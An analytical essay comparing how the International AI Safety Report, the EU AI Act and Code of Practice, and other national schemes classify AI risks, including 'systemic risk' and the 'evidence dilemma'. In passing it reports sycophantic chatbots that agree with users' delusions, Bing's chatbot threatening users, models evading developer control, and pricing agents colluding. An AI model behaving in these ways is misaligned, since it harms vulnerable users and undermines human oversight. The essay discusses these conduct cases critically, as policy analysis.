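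The 2026 edition removed six sections, all from malfunctions and systemic risks, and added one on human autonomy. Malicious use kept its four sections, so its share rose from four of thirteen to four of eight. An official who learns what AI risk is from the table of contents will now think that half of it is malicious use.

Besides the two reasons in Bengio's foreword, high uncertainty and the new UN Panel, the edition cites the Bletchley Declaration, which linked frontier AI with misuse, control and cybersecurity and mentioned fairness and privacy among AI's broader effects. The cut therefore has a basis in a text that governments had signed. Uncertainty can't have been the only test, though. The 2025 edition listed scams, biased outputs and privacy violations together as well-established harms. A year later bias and privacy had lost their sections, but scams still had one, even though Bengio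 and colleagues acknowledge robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media.

The UN Panel could not fill the gap yet either, because it had not met when the 2026 edition came out. That edition also dropped the sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research. Its note on scope does not mention these topics, and the Indian minister who wrote one of the forewords still lists concentration of power among the edition's subjects.

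### A sorting rule and four cases

The Safety Report has no official procedure for sorting, but its definitions suggest one:

1. Did someone intend the harm? If so, it is malicious use.
2. If not, did the AI system fail? If so, it is a malfunction.
3. If not, does the harm come from wide deployment? If so, it is a systemic risk.

Asking the questions in this order puts each risk in at most one category. This is stricter than the Safety Report, in which Bengio and colleagues write that the categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive" and offer them as a way to analyse different mechanisms of harm.

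Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice and phones her father to ask for money. This is malicious use, and the obvious people to act are the police. The voice tool has worked very well. In one study that the 2026 edition cites, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. But the tool's developer may have built a safeguard against cloning strangers' voices, and it may have failed. Anyone who classifies the case as malicious use and stops there won't check for that failure.

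The 2026 edition treats wrong medical advice from a chatbot as a malfunction, and cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. But whether a system failed depends on what it was for, and the Council's first draft on general-purpose AI was based on the idea that such systems have no intended purpose. The 2026 edition defines reliability as working "as intended by the developer or user", and those intentions can differ. A patient who asks about a rash intends to get a correct answer, while the developer may have written in the terms of service that the product is not for medical use. A wrong answer would then be a malfunction according to the patient's intention, but misuse without malice according to the developer's.

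The third case, a fall in entry-level jobs, is a systemic risk because nobody set out to harm young workers and the software has to work reasonably well for employers to need fewer of them. When the 2026 edition appeared, the evidence for such a fall was mixed. Studies from the United States and Denmark had found no effect of AI on overall employment. Other research had found that, since the release of ChatGPT, employment in the most exposed occupations had declined among younger Americans but held steady or risen among older workers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point about single actors applies here, because one employer who keeps hiring juniors will not change the trend. Deciding what to do therefore falls to governments, schools and perhaps unions.

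The rule works worst on the fourth case, in which a chatbot flatters a distressed user for weeks, agrees with his delusions, and plays some part in his suicide. Nobody intended this. The second question has two reasonable answers, because the chatbot failed the user but may have done just what its training rewarded. Common training methods use people's ratings of answers, and people often rate agreement highly. If we say that the chatbot did not fail, we go on to the third question, which is hard to answer because one death does not require wide deployment, though wide deployment turns rare cases into many. The 2026 edition reports that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 490,000 people, show signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. It also warns that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness.

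The most natural answer under the rule is probably malfunction. But the 2026 edition discusses chatbot-linked suicides under malicious use, in its section on manipulation, and under systemic risks, in its section on human autonomy. It places manipulation under malicious use even though it acknowledges that some manipulative effects are unintended and names products that developers have optimised for engagement.

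The choice of heading matters because it tends to affect which remedies are proposed. Under malicious use, a reader will look for a culprit among the users and find none. Under malfunctions, the developer has a defective product to repair and perhaps to pay for. In the section on human autonomy, the proposed remedies include teaching people to use AI well and "reliance drills", in which organisations check whether their staff depend on it too much. These may be good ideas, but they rely on teachers and employers to act first.

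Researchers have also argued about this problem with the older pair of categories, accident and misuse. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader placed negligence between the two, since a negligent developer does not intend harm but is not just unlucky. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" does assign blame when a company has released a product, as people blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thought the word "structural" was more likely to suggest that nobody in particular had done wrong. If he is right, a company facing questions about its chatbot has a reason to prefer that the risk be classed as systemic.

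Harm from negligence can also fit none of the three categories. The Uber engineers did not mean to hurt anyone, the car detected the victim, and a single test vehicle is not wide deployment. Most people would sensibly extend "failure" to cover the car, engineers and company together, but then the AI system is no longer what malfunctioned.

### Dobbe's objection

A week after the 2025 edition appeared, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that it confuses safety with the reliability of models. He draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that Nancy Leveson helped to found and that has dealt with software in dangerous settings for decades. It treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and working procedures, so a model on its own can't be safe or unsafe.

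Reliability is not enough to make a system safe. A facial recognition system can be almost perfectly accurate, and that accuracy can make it very effective for persecuting a minority. High reliability is also not always necessary for safety. Weather models often get the forecast wrong, but flying remains safe because crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

Dobbe's most specific complaint is about the malfunctions heading. The 2025 edition introduced it with the statement that serious risks can arise "even when users have no intention to cause harm". He asks why the user's intentions should be what counts. Once developers know that their models invent facts, they can foresee the harm, so he thinks calling it unintended is misleading. Talking about users may also shift responsibility to them. He borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this, meaning that a person with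 little control over an automated system takes the blame when it goes wrong, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash.

He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because engineers make a system safe for a particular use and a general-purpose model has no particular use. He would choose simpler, more specialised software for many safety-critical jobs.

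Dobbe also credits the 2025 edition of the Safety Report with defining system safety much as he does, including organisational structures and human factors, and with discussing competitive pressure and the information that companies keep from governments. He regrets that the executive summary leaves system safety out. The Safety Report deserves more credit than he gives it. The interim report's section on product functionality had already listed overstated capabilities and unexpected interactions after release among the ways a product can fail, and neither is a fault of the model alone. The facial recognition example also fits the three headings, since it would come under malicious use. It is evidence against treating reliable models as safe, but a reader can make or avoid that mistake under any set of headings.

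The technical slant probably comes partly from the mandate. The interim report says that it discusses technical methods of reducing risk but not policy interventions. A body that may not recommend policy can safely discuss filters and training methods, but discussing a licence for operators or a ban in hospitals would look like advice. As a result, the remedies described at length are mostly those that developers can apply to their own models. Dobbe's objection is right about this, and better headings would not fix the problem.

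His complaint about intentions, however, was easy to address. The 2026 edition now defines malfunctions as cases where systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways", without mentioning the user. The definition still doesn't specify whose expectations count. The edition also has a section on how society can absorb shocks from AI, and it describes deciding who is liable for an AI agent's mistakes as a challenge for policymakers. Dobbe was among its informal reviewers and may have influenced the new definition, though nobody has said so publicly.

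### Other ways to divide the risks

Peter Slattery of MIT and his colleagues launched the AI Risk Repository in August 2024, after collecting more than 700 risks from 43 earlier lists. They found that one scheme was not enough, so they made two. The first classifies causes by whether a human or an AI brought about the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The second sorts risks into seven subject areas, including misinformation, privacy and security, malicious actors, and AI system failures.

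The repository's causal questions are independent of each other, so a user can answer all of them for every case. The flattering chatbot is classified as an unintentional harm caused by an AI after deployment, and nobody has to decide whether it "failed". The question about timing also allows copyright to be classified as a risk that arises before deployment. The disadvantage is that three questions and seven areas are harder to remember than three headings, and too many for a minister to build a speech around.

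China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2024, began with two classes of risk, those inherent in the technology and those from its application. Inherent risks include flaws in models, data and systems, so the wrong medical advice would be an inherent risk and the voice scam an application risk. Criminal and careless use can both fall in the second class, because the framework does not sort risks by intent. It placed the possibility of AI escaping human control under ethics, where readers of the Safety Report would be unlikely to look for it.

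A second version of the Chinese scheme, in September 2025, added a third class for derivative risks, the wider effects of AI use on society and the environment. The three classes now cover the technology, its use and society at large, which brings the scheme close to the Safety Report's. China nominated an expert to the Safety Report's advisory panel, so borrowing is possible. But people could easily reach this division on their own, and the Chinese scheme keeps its own names for the classes.

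The UN Panel shares vocabulary with the Safety Report but does not organise its work by the three headings. Its seven domains, such as agriculture and child safety, are areas of life rather than ways that harm comes about. This suits a body that has to assess opportunities as well as risks, because intent is not a useful way to sort the benefits of AI in farming. Sorting by domain can also change which part of government handles a case. If the user who died was fifteen, the case belongs under child safety, and a ministry for children or education can take it up without first settling whether the chatbot malfunctioned. Bengio leads both bodies, so the difference cannot be due to unfamiliarity with the three headings.

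### Who has taken up the split

Governments have mostly repeated the three headings when describing the Safety Report or introducing the subject. The Australian government's page on the 2025 edition, for example, lists all three. This shows that the categories reached a ministry, but it is weak evidence that the ministry uses them in its own thinking about risk, because a summary naturally follows the report's headings.

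In July 2024, two months after the interim report, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, with its own list of twelve risks. In a footnote, NIST suggests that organisations could group them into technical risks "or risk from malfunction", misuse by humans "or malicious use", and societal risks "or systemic risks", and says that it derived the grouping partly from the interim report. This is stronger evidence of the report's influence than a summary would be, because NIST applied the categories to risks that the Safety Report had not chosen. It also put data privacy in all three groups. But NIST offered the grouping as one possibility, and the guide is voluntary.

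The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a working group wrote at Governor Newsom's request and published in June 2025, uses the split in its discussion of risks and credits the Safety Report. However, it uses the term "foundation models" instead of general-purpose AI, and it describes malfunctions as cases where people without malice use a model as intended and cause harm anyway. It therefore keeps the focus on users that Dobbe had criticised in February. Rishi Bommasani, one of the working group's lead writers, was also in the Safety Report's writing group, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the working group's three leaders, was later an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition.

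India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 use some of the same terms but arrange them differently. Malicious uses, systemic risks and loss of control are separate entries in a longer list that also includes bias and national security. The list has no heading for malfunctions, so loss of control is not grouped under one.

None of these documents is binding, and the three-way split is hard to find in binding rules. The EU's AI Act sorts AI mainly by use and, for general-purpose models, by capability. California offers the best test because it passed SB 53 three months after the report that used the three headings. The law defines a single "catastrophic risk", in which one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious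 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

The first of these is malicious use, the last is loss of control, and the second could be either. Legislators had little reason to keep the headings, because a statute has to specify who must do what, and calling something a malfunction does not establish whether the duty lies with the developer, the deploying company or the user. The definition does not cover systemic risks in the Safety Report's sense. Lost entry-level jobs, for example, do not come from a single incident, so no developer could report them as one.

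## The different meanings of "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act, unlike California's law, uses the phrase "systemic risk", but in a different sense from the Safety Report. Bank regulators had used the phrase for decades before either document, with a narrower meaning.

### Banks and online platforms

In finance, a risk is systemic if one failure can spread through a connected system. Suppose a bank goes bankrupt owing €50 million to a second bank, which has only €40 million of capital. The second bank fails too, and its creditors lose money even if they never dealt with the first. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) traces the idea's entry into policy to a 1990 report from the Bank for International Settlements on payments between banks. A much-cited definition by the economist George Kaufman refers to breakdowns in an entire system, "as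 opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". A fraud that ruins one large bank and nobody else is therefore not systemic, however large the loss.

Other fields then adopted the phrase and used it more broadly. In 2003 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, applied it to risks that affect the systems society depends on, such as health, transport and telecommunications. Its examples included terrorism and food safety.

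The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 brought the term "systemic risk" into the regulation of online platforms. The Act does not define the term but lists four groups of systemic risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and a mixed group that includes gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must assess these risks. In this law, a risk is systemic mainly because of how many people the service reaches.

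### The AI Act's definition

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the model to the companies and products that build on it.

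The last condition partly keeps the financial meaning, but a flaw in a model spreads only from supplier to customer, whereas banks can cause each other to fail. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) adds that financial systemic risk arises within the network of banks and markets, while much of the risk the Act covers comes from a model's interaction with society.

The first condition has no equivalent in finance, where a crisis can start at an unremarkable bank. Hacker and colleagues think the condition is a mistake because the Act combines two separate questions: what counts as a systemic risk and which companies should have to deal with it. A legislature may have good reasons to spare small developers, but that doesn't mean small or old models are harmless. Developers have built older language models into many applications, and some of those may be harder to update than the newest chatbot.

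The Act uses a threshold for training computation to identify the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* page states that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The threshold is a hundred times the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose AI and a tenth of California's figure for frontier models. In late 2024, the Commission estimated that a training run at the EU threshold would cost tens of millions of euros.

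A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the training compute threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because it has many users. The Commission's *Recital 111* page describes the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. It was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the consolidated text of July 2026. Because the threshold measures the computation used in training, it is little guide to how deeply a society depends on a model.

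### Four risks that companies must assess

The definition leaves open which risks a company should look for. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, fills much of that gap. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to models in the systemic tier. Bengio was one of the chairs who led the drafting, so he was working with the EU's meaning of "systemic risk" while chairing a report that used a different one.

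Companies that sign must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, where people can no longer oversee an AI system
- cyber offence, such as attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, which distorts people's behaviour through persuasion or deception

The four named risks are a minimum. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks across five broad types, which repeat the Act's own list, from public health to society as a whole. The Commission had said that the Code should not redefine the Act's key concepts, and formally it doesn't. But every signatory has to work through the Code's list, so it will shape what compliance staff understand by "systemic risk" far more than the definition in Article 3(65) does.

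### The lists side by side

Neither of the systemic risks in the 2026 Safety Report, labour-market impacts and risks to human autonomy, is among the Code's four.

| Risk | EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Safety Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Systemic | Malicious use (biological and chemical weapons) |
| Cyber offence | Systemic | Malicious use |
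| Loss of control | Systemic | Malfunction |
| Harmful manipulation | Systemic | Malicious use, with some overlap with human autonomy |
| Labour-market impacts | Not named | Systemic |
| Risks to human autonomy | Not named, except as manipulation | Systemic |

The two schemes also differ in structure. The Safety Report treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories from systemic risk, whereas in the AI Act they can be causes of it. *Recital 110* lists misuse and model reliability among the conditions that influence systemic risk. Changing the labels would therefore not be enough to convert one scheme into the other.

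The Act doesn't clearly exclude job losses either. A large fall in employment would affect the EU market and society as a whole, and a company could identify it in its own search for risks. But job losses may not meet the first condition, that the risk be specific to the most advanced models. If employers can replace junior staff with a cheap model well below the state of the art, a company would have a reasonable argument for leaving job losses out.

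In a footnote to the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues warn that the Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". That wording matches the European Commission's questions and answers, not Article 3(65), but it omits the end of the Commission's sentence, which limits the risks to those "from the most advanced" models. Without that limit, the footnote is a poor guide to the law, because mass unemployment would also be a large-scale harm. On its web page about the Code, the Commission shortens the definition the other way, to "risks from the most advanced models", and drops the scale of the harm.

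### Interacting agents

The UN Panel's report uses the term in another sense, describing how "novel systemic risks emerge, including miscoordination, conflict and collusion" when several AI agents interact and adapt to each other. Agents with the same goal may get in each other's way, agents with opposed goals may escalate a dispute, and rival shops' pricing agents may learn to keep prices high without being told to.

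In AI policy, the meaning of "systemic risk" closest to the original one in finance is the risk that arises from interactions among AI agents. A system of agents can fail even when every agent works as its owner intended, so testing them one at a time may not reveal the risk. The Code of Practice addresses this problem indirectly. According to Hacker and colleagues, it lists a model's tendency to collude with other models, and its interactions with them, as possible sources of systemic risk, though neither is one of the Code's four systemic risks.

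Later in the same report, however, the Panel uses the phrase differently, calling sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users, "a systemic risk with documented consequences". Sycophancy can cause harm without other agents or a chain of failures, so its harm is systemic only in the sense that the same fault recurs across a very large number of conversations. The report doesn't define "systemic risk", so readers have to work out its meaning from each passage.

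Hacker and colleagues propose a scheme that covers both. Its four levels are systemic risks from a single widely used model, from several models that fail together, from models inside large platforms, and from models inside institutions such as courts or banks. Sycophancy would belong to the first level, and colluding agents would roughly fit the second. Kasirzadeh later joined the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report, which kept its own, simpler definition.

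### Mistakes in translation

Suppose an official in Brussels reads in the 2026 Safety Report that the evidence on systemic risks is early and partly mixed, which is a fair summary of the report's sections on jobs and autonomy. If the official repeats this in a discussion of the AI Act, colleagues will conclude that the Act's duties are based on weak evidence. But the same report describes the evidence on cybersecurity risks as robust, and cyber offence is one of the four risks that signatories have to assess.

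The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. The Code's named risks don't require OpenAI to study how its models affect employment. But a trade union that has read the Safety Report may think EU law requires this, because the law obliges companies to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks.

Incident reporting could also mislead people about what "systemic risk" means. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives a signatory ten days to file an initial report after learning that a model in the systemic tier led to someone's death, and two days after learning that one seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The duty to report depends on which model was involved, so one suicide after weeks of flattery from a chatbot could trigger a report under rules for "systemic" models, although a single death is not a systemic risk in any of the senses above. The Code sets no deadline for reporting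 a slow decline in entry-level hiring.

Counting the documents that use "systemic risk" hides these differences in meaning. The count would include the American guide that offers "systemic risks" as another name for societal risks, India's guidelines, the AI Act, the Safety Report and the UN Panel's report. A chart of the results would show the term spreading across three continents, but much of that spread would be governments using the same term for different concerns.

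### Ambiguity as a tool

Vague wording is sometimes deliberate, and diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. A famous example is UN Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967. The English text called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" without saying whether this meant all of them, while the French text could more easily be read as meaning all. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously. The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg similarly argued in 1984 that unclear language lets people in organisations act together despite different aims, without settling them first.

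The Code of Practice seems to have benefited from the ambiguity of "systemic risk". Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension in its working groups. Large American technology companies and people worried about existential risk wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers. Others wanted equal attention for harms such as discrimination, which already affect many people but are harder for companies to measure and cost. The final Code gave something to both sides. It includes fundamental rights among its five broad types of risk, but they are almost absent from the four risks that companies must always assess. The Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed the Code on 1 August 2025, one day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The negotiators might well have missed that date if they had insisted on settling what "systemic" meant.

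This defence applies only to texts that people had to agree on. Nobody negotiated a shared meaning of "systemic risk" between the AI Act and the Safety Report, so their conflicting uses of the term did not help secure anyone's agreement. The Safety Report could have avoided the conflict by keeping "societal harms", which the British discussion paper for Bletchley had used for much the same group of risks.

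Even where vagueness helps people sign, someone has to settle the meaning later. Carey argues that the AI Act gives the appearance of regulatory action while leaving the scope of systemic risk unresolved, which leaves key decisions to the companies it regulates. This argument is weaker for the four risks the Code names, because a signatory can't decide that cyber offence, for example, is out of scope, but it holds for all other risks.

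A general-purpose model that many employers use to screen job applicants might mark women down. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and its recitals mention discriminatory content. But the model's developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models, because simpler software has discriminated in this way since the 2010s. Hacker and colleagues expect the Commission to concentrate on the four named risks when it supervises model developers, and to leave cases like this, at least at first, to the separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. If they are right, those who wanted equal treatment for discrimination influenced the Code's wording but mostly failed to get that treatment.

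## The evidence dilemma: the argument and its spread

The phrase "evidence dilemma" appears to originate in the Safety Report, unlike "general-purpose AI" and "systemic risk", which were already in use. It refers to a government's choice between acting on weak evidence that AI is dangerous and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. The underlying problem is much older than AI, and people who agree that governments face it still disagree about what to do.

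### The wording in 2025 and 2026

Bengio presented the dilemma as one of the 2025 edition's key findings and repeated it almost word for word in the chapter on risk management. AI advances quickly and unpredictably, so policymakers will often have to decide without much scientific evidence. If they act early, their measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". If they wait, society may be unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

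The 2025 edition illustrates the problem because it was out of date by the time it was published. Writing ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out eight weeks later, OpenAI shared early test results for its o3 model, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note asking readers to keep these results in mind when reading the risk assessments. There was still no public information about how o3 performed in real use, so the results showed that capabilities had risen but not what this meant for risk.

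Bengio also mentions two kinds of scheme that may ease the dilemma. In the first, new evidence of a risk triggers particular safeguards. In the second, developers have to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. He presents them together, but they have opposite defaults. When there is no good evidence either way, a company can release its model under the first but not under the second. Much of the disagreement about the dilemma is about which default is better.

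The phrase has a larger role in the 2026 edition, where Bengio and colleagues say the aim of their work is to help policymakers with the evidence dilemma. They also use the dilemma to justify the edition's narrower scope. They argue that the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest, so they concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

The 2026 report changes the wording on both sides of the dilemma. Early measures that might have been "unnecessary" in the 2025 report could now be "even harmful", and the executive summary warns of "entrenching ineffective interventions". This makes acting early look riskier, because an entrenched rule can not only waste money but also keep a government from adopting a better one later. The new wording also makes waiting look less reasonable. In 2025 the alternative to early action was to wait for "stronger" evidence, which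 a government might get within months. In 2026 it is mostly to wait for "conclusive" evidence, which may never arrive for a technology that changes this fast.

### Collingridge and the precautionary principle

The best-known precursor of the evidence dilemma is the "dilemma of control", which the British scholar David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, society can still change it easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Rules based on that view would have dealt with the dust but missed nearly everything people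 later disliked about cars.

For Collingridge, the problem with waiting is that the technology becomes entrenched. The 2025 Safety Report focuses more on the risk that a sudden leap will cause harm before anyone is ready, which could happen even with a model that hardly anybody uses yet. The 2026 edition returns to entrenchment but applies it to regulation. This is a fair extension of Collingridge's idea, since people come to depend on rules as well as on technologies.

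Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse and whose mistakes are easy to correct. This advice works better for some AI models than for others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it the same day, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

The other main ancestor is the precautionary principle, which grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s. Governments agreed on an influential version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, declaring that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Unlike the principle, the evidence dilemma describes the choice governments face without favoring either side, so it suits an assessment that may not recommend policy.

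The Rio version of the precautionary principle calls for "cost-effective" measures, so governments must consider what a measure costs. Stronger versions drop this condition and require anyone who introduces a technology to prove that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that, taken literally, these versions forbid regulation too, because regulation also creates risks. For example, a ban on a new medicine leaves some patients untreated. A statement of the evidence dilemma takes account of Sunstein's objection only if it mentions the risks of acting early.

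### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows how the parts of the argument fit together. The numbers are invented.

Suppose a harm is real with probability p and would cost society L. A measure that costs C would avert a share e of the harm. If the government waits, conclusive evidence of a real harm arrives in time with probability q, and the government then takes the same measure, at the same cost and with the same effect. If the evidence doesn't arrive in time, society suffers the whole harm. The expected costs are:

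- acting now: C + p(1 − e)L
- waiting: p[q(C + (1 − e)L) + (1 − q)L]

A government that acts now pays C for certain, while one that waits pays it only with probability pq. Subtracting one expression from the other shows that acting now is cheaper when

p(1 − q)eL > C(1 − pq)

The left side is the expected harm that acting early would prevent but waiting would not. The right side is the expected extra government spending from acting early.

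Let p = 0.1, L = 1000, C = 20 and e = 0.5. Acting now costs 20 + 50 = 70, and waiting costs 100 − 48q. The two costs are equal when q = 30/48 = 0.625, so the government should act now if it thinks the chance of timely evidence is below 62.5%, and otherwise wait.

Whether to act now or wait depends heavily on p. When p is below 0.04, waiting is always better. If p is 0.05, acting now is better only when q is below about 0.21, and if p is 0.2, only when q is below about 0.83. Two officials who both put the chance of timely evidence at one half could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one puts the chance of harm at 0.05 and the other at 0.2.

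The model also shows why measures that produce evidence are attractive. Suppose q is 0.5, so acting now costs 70 and waiting costs 76. A reporting rule that costs 2 and raises q to 0.8 would lower the cost of waiting to 61.6, or 63.6 including the rule, which is less than either original option. The government should be willing to pay up to 8.4 for such a rule. But in this model, a measure that produces evidence is worth having only if it produces enough to change the decision. A rule that raised q only to 0.6 would waste money, because waiting would still cost 71.2 before paying for the rule, and the government should act now anyway.

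The model rests on several assumptions, and relaxing them doesn't always favour the same side:

- Late action works as well as early action, provided the evidence comes in time. If late action is less effective, the case for acting now is stronger.
- The government cannot cancel an early measure. If it can stop paying once the harm turns out not to be real, acting now becomes cheaper.
- An early measure doesn't get in the way of a better one. If it does, the case for waiting is stronger.
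- Evidence is never wrong. False alarms would make waiting more expensive, because the government would sometimes pay for a measure it didn't need.
- The government cares only about average costs. If it would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, it has more reason to act early.

### Can evidence arrive in time?

In his 2025 wording, Bengio gives sudden leaps in capabilities as the reason waiting might fail. In the model, this is a claim that q is low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, takes the phrase "evidence dilemma" from the 2025 edition. It accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, and that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable for severe harms. But the researchers think AI does not usually make large jumps as long as inputs increase steadily, even if the overall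 pace picks up. They therefore leave some risks until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. They expect to see these risks coming, provided safety research speeds up along with everything else.

Even smooth progress can be too fast for a legislature. The United Nations report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if a law takes two years to pass and come into force, the tasks become about 11 to 64 times longer. A company can change the safeguards on its own model much faster, so it may be able to act on evidence that arrives too late for a legislature.

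Cybersecurity provides evidence for both sides. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the UN Panel reports a best score of 83.1% for models previewed in 2026, up from 22.6% a year earlier. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025, because it had begun using advanced models to look for them. Anyone who had waited for proof that AI could find serious flaws in widely used software would have had very little time to prepare. On the other hand, the evidence came early enough to give defenders a head start because the developers tested their models before general release and were willing to delay it, limiting access at first to a group of organisations.

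The chance of getting evidence in time also varies by risk. A fall in entry-level hiring shows up gradually in employment statistics, so a government can respond as it happens. For chatbots that encourage delusions, the evidence includes documented deaths, and gathering more means waiting for more people to be hurt. For an engineered pandemic, there might be no conclusive evidence until the pandemic has begun. Treating these as a single evidence dilemma for AI hides the differences between them, and a government could sensibly act early on one risk and wait on another.

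### The case for waiting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several statements of the case for waiting, then argues against it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence "is not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate such predictions. If they are right, nobody knows p, and anyone using the formula above can get the answer they want by choosing p to suit.

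Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs AI companies, argued that governments should keep the existing rules until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. The argument is serious regardless of his firm's investments. If a would-be poisoner could find a chatbot's instructions with a search engine, L should include only the additional harm that the chatbot makes possible, which may be small.

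Advocates of waiting need not believe that AI is safe. In later writing, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" and argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. For example, restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems. They prefer measures useful across many possible futures, such as better defences against cyberattacks. The argument is strong because, if it is right, early action can cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent. In the model, if C is above 50, acting now is the worse choice even when timely evidence is impossible.

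The 2026 Safety Report offers some support for this view. It points out that developers increasingly improve models by letting them use more computation when they answer questions. This may make thresholds for training computation, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, less effective. The EU adopted its threshold in 2024, and within two years experts were questioning training computation as a measure of capability. The European Commission can adjust the number, but that doesn't help much if training computation is the wrong measure.

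Narayanan and Kapoor's point about probabilities is less convincing when it is used against all early action. A government that waits is also betting that the harm is unlikely or that the evidence will come in time. They can reply that measures useful in many futures don't need a precise estimate of the probability of harm. That is true of better cyber defence, which is worth having anyway. But if a measure is useful only when a particular danger is real, somebody still has to judge how likely that danger is.

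### High standards of evidence as a delaying tactic

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that governments which demand a lot of evidence before acting will neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is biased. One source of bias is that companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023, sometimes threatened users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong, so other developers and regulators could learn little from it.

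Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can train a language model to avoid openly hateful statements about a group and check that it does. The same model may still make prejudiced associations that are harder to detect, and a policy based only on clear findings will tend to miss them.

A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that these successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Even if every flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would have been a 39% chance of nine successes in a row. A few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that the risk is low, especially since the models keep changing.

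Their most serious charge is that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as they did with tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three unattributed quotations, which are hard to tell apart, and invite readers to guess which come from the debate about AI. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer opposing action on climate change, and one is from a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress criticised SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

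The quiz proves less than it seems to, because the objection "the evidence is too weak to justify this" is true of some proposals and false of others. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had said so the year before. There was much less evidence in 2024 that AI would cause mass casualties. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against jumping to conclusions from quotations taken out of context. The historical cases are a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but they don't show whether the evidence for a particular AI risk is good enough.

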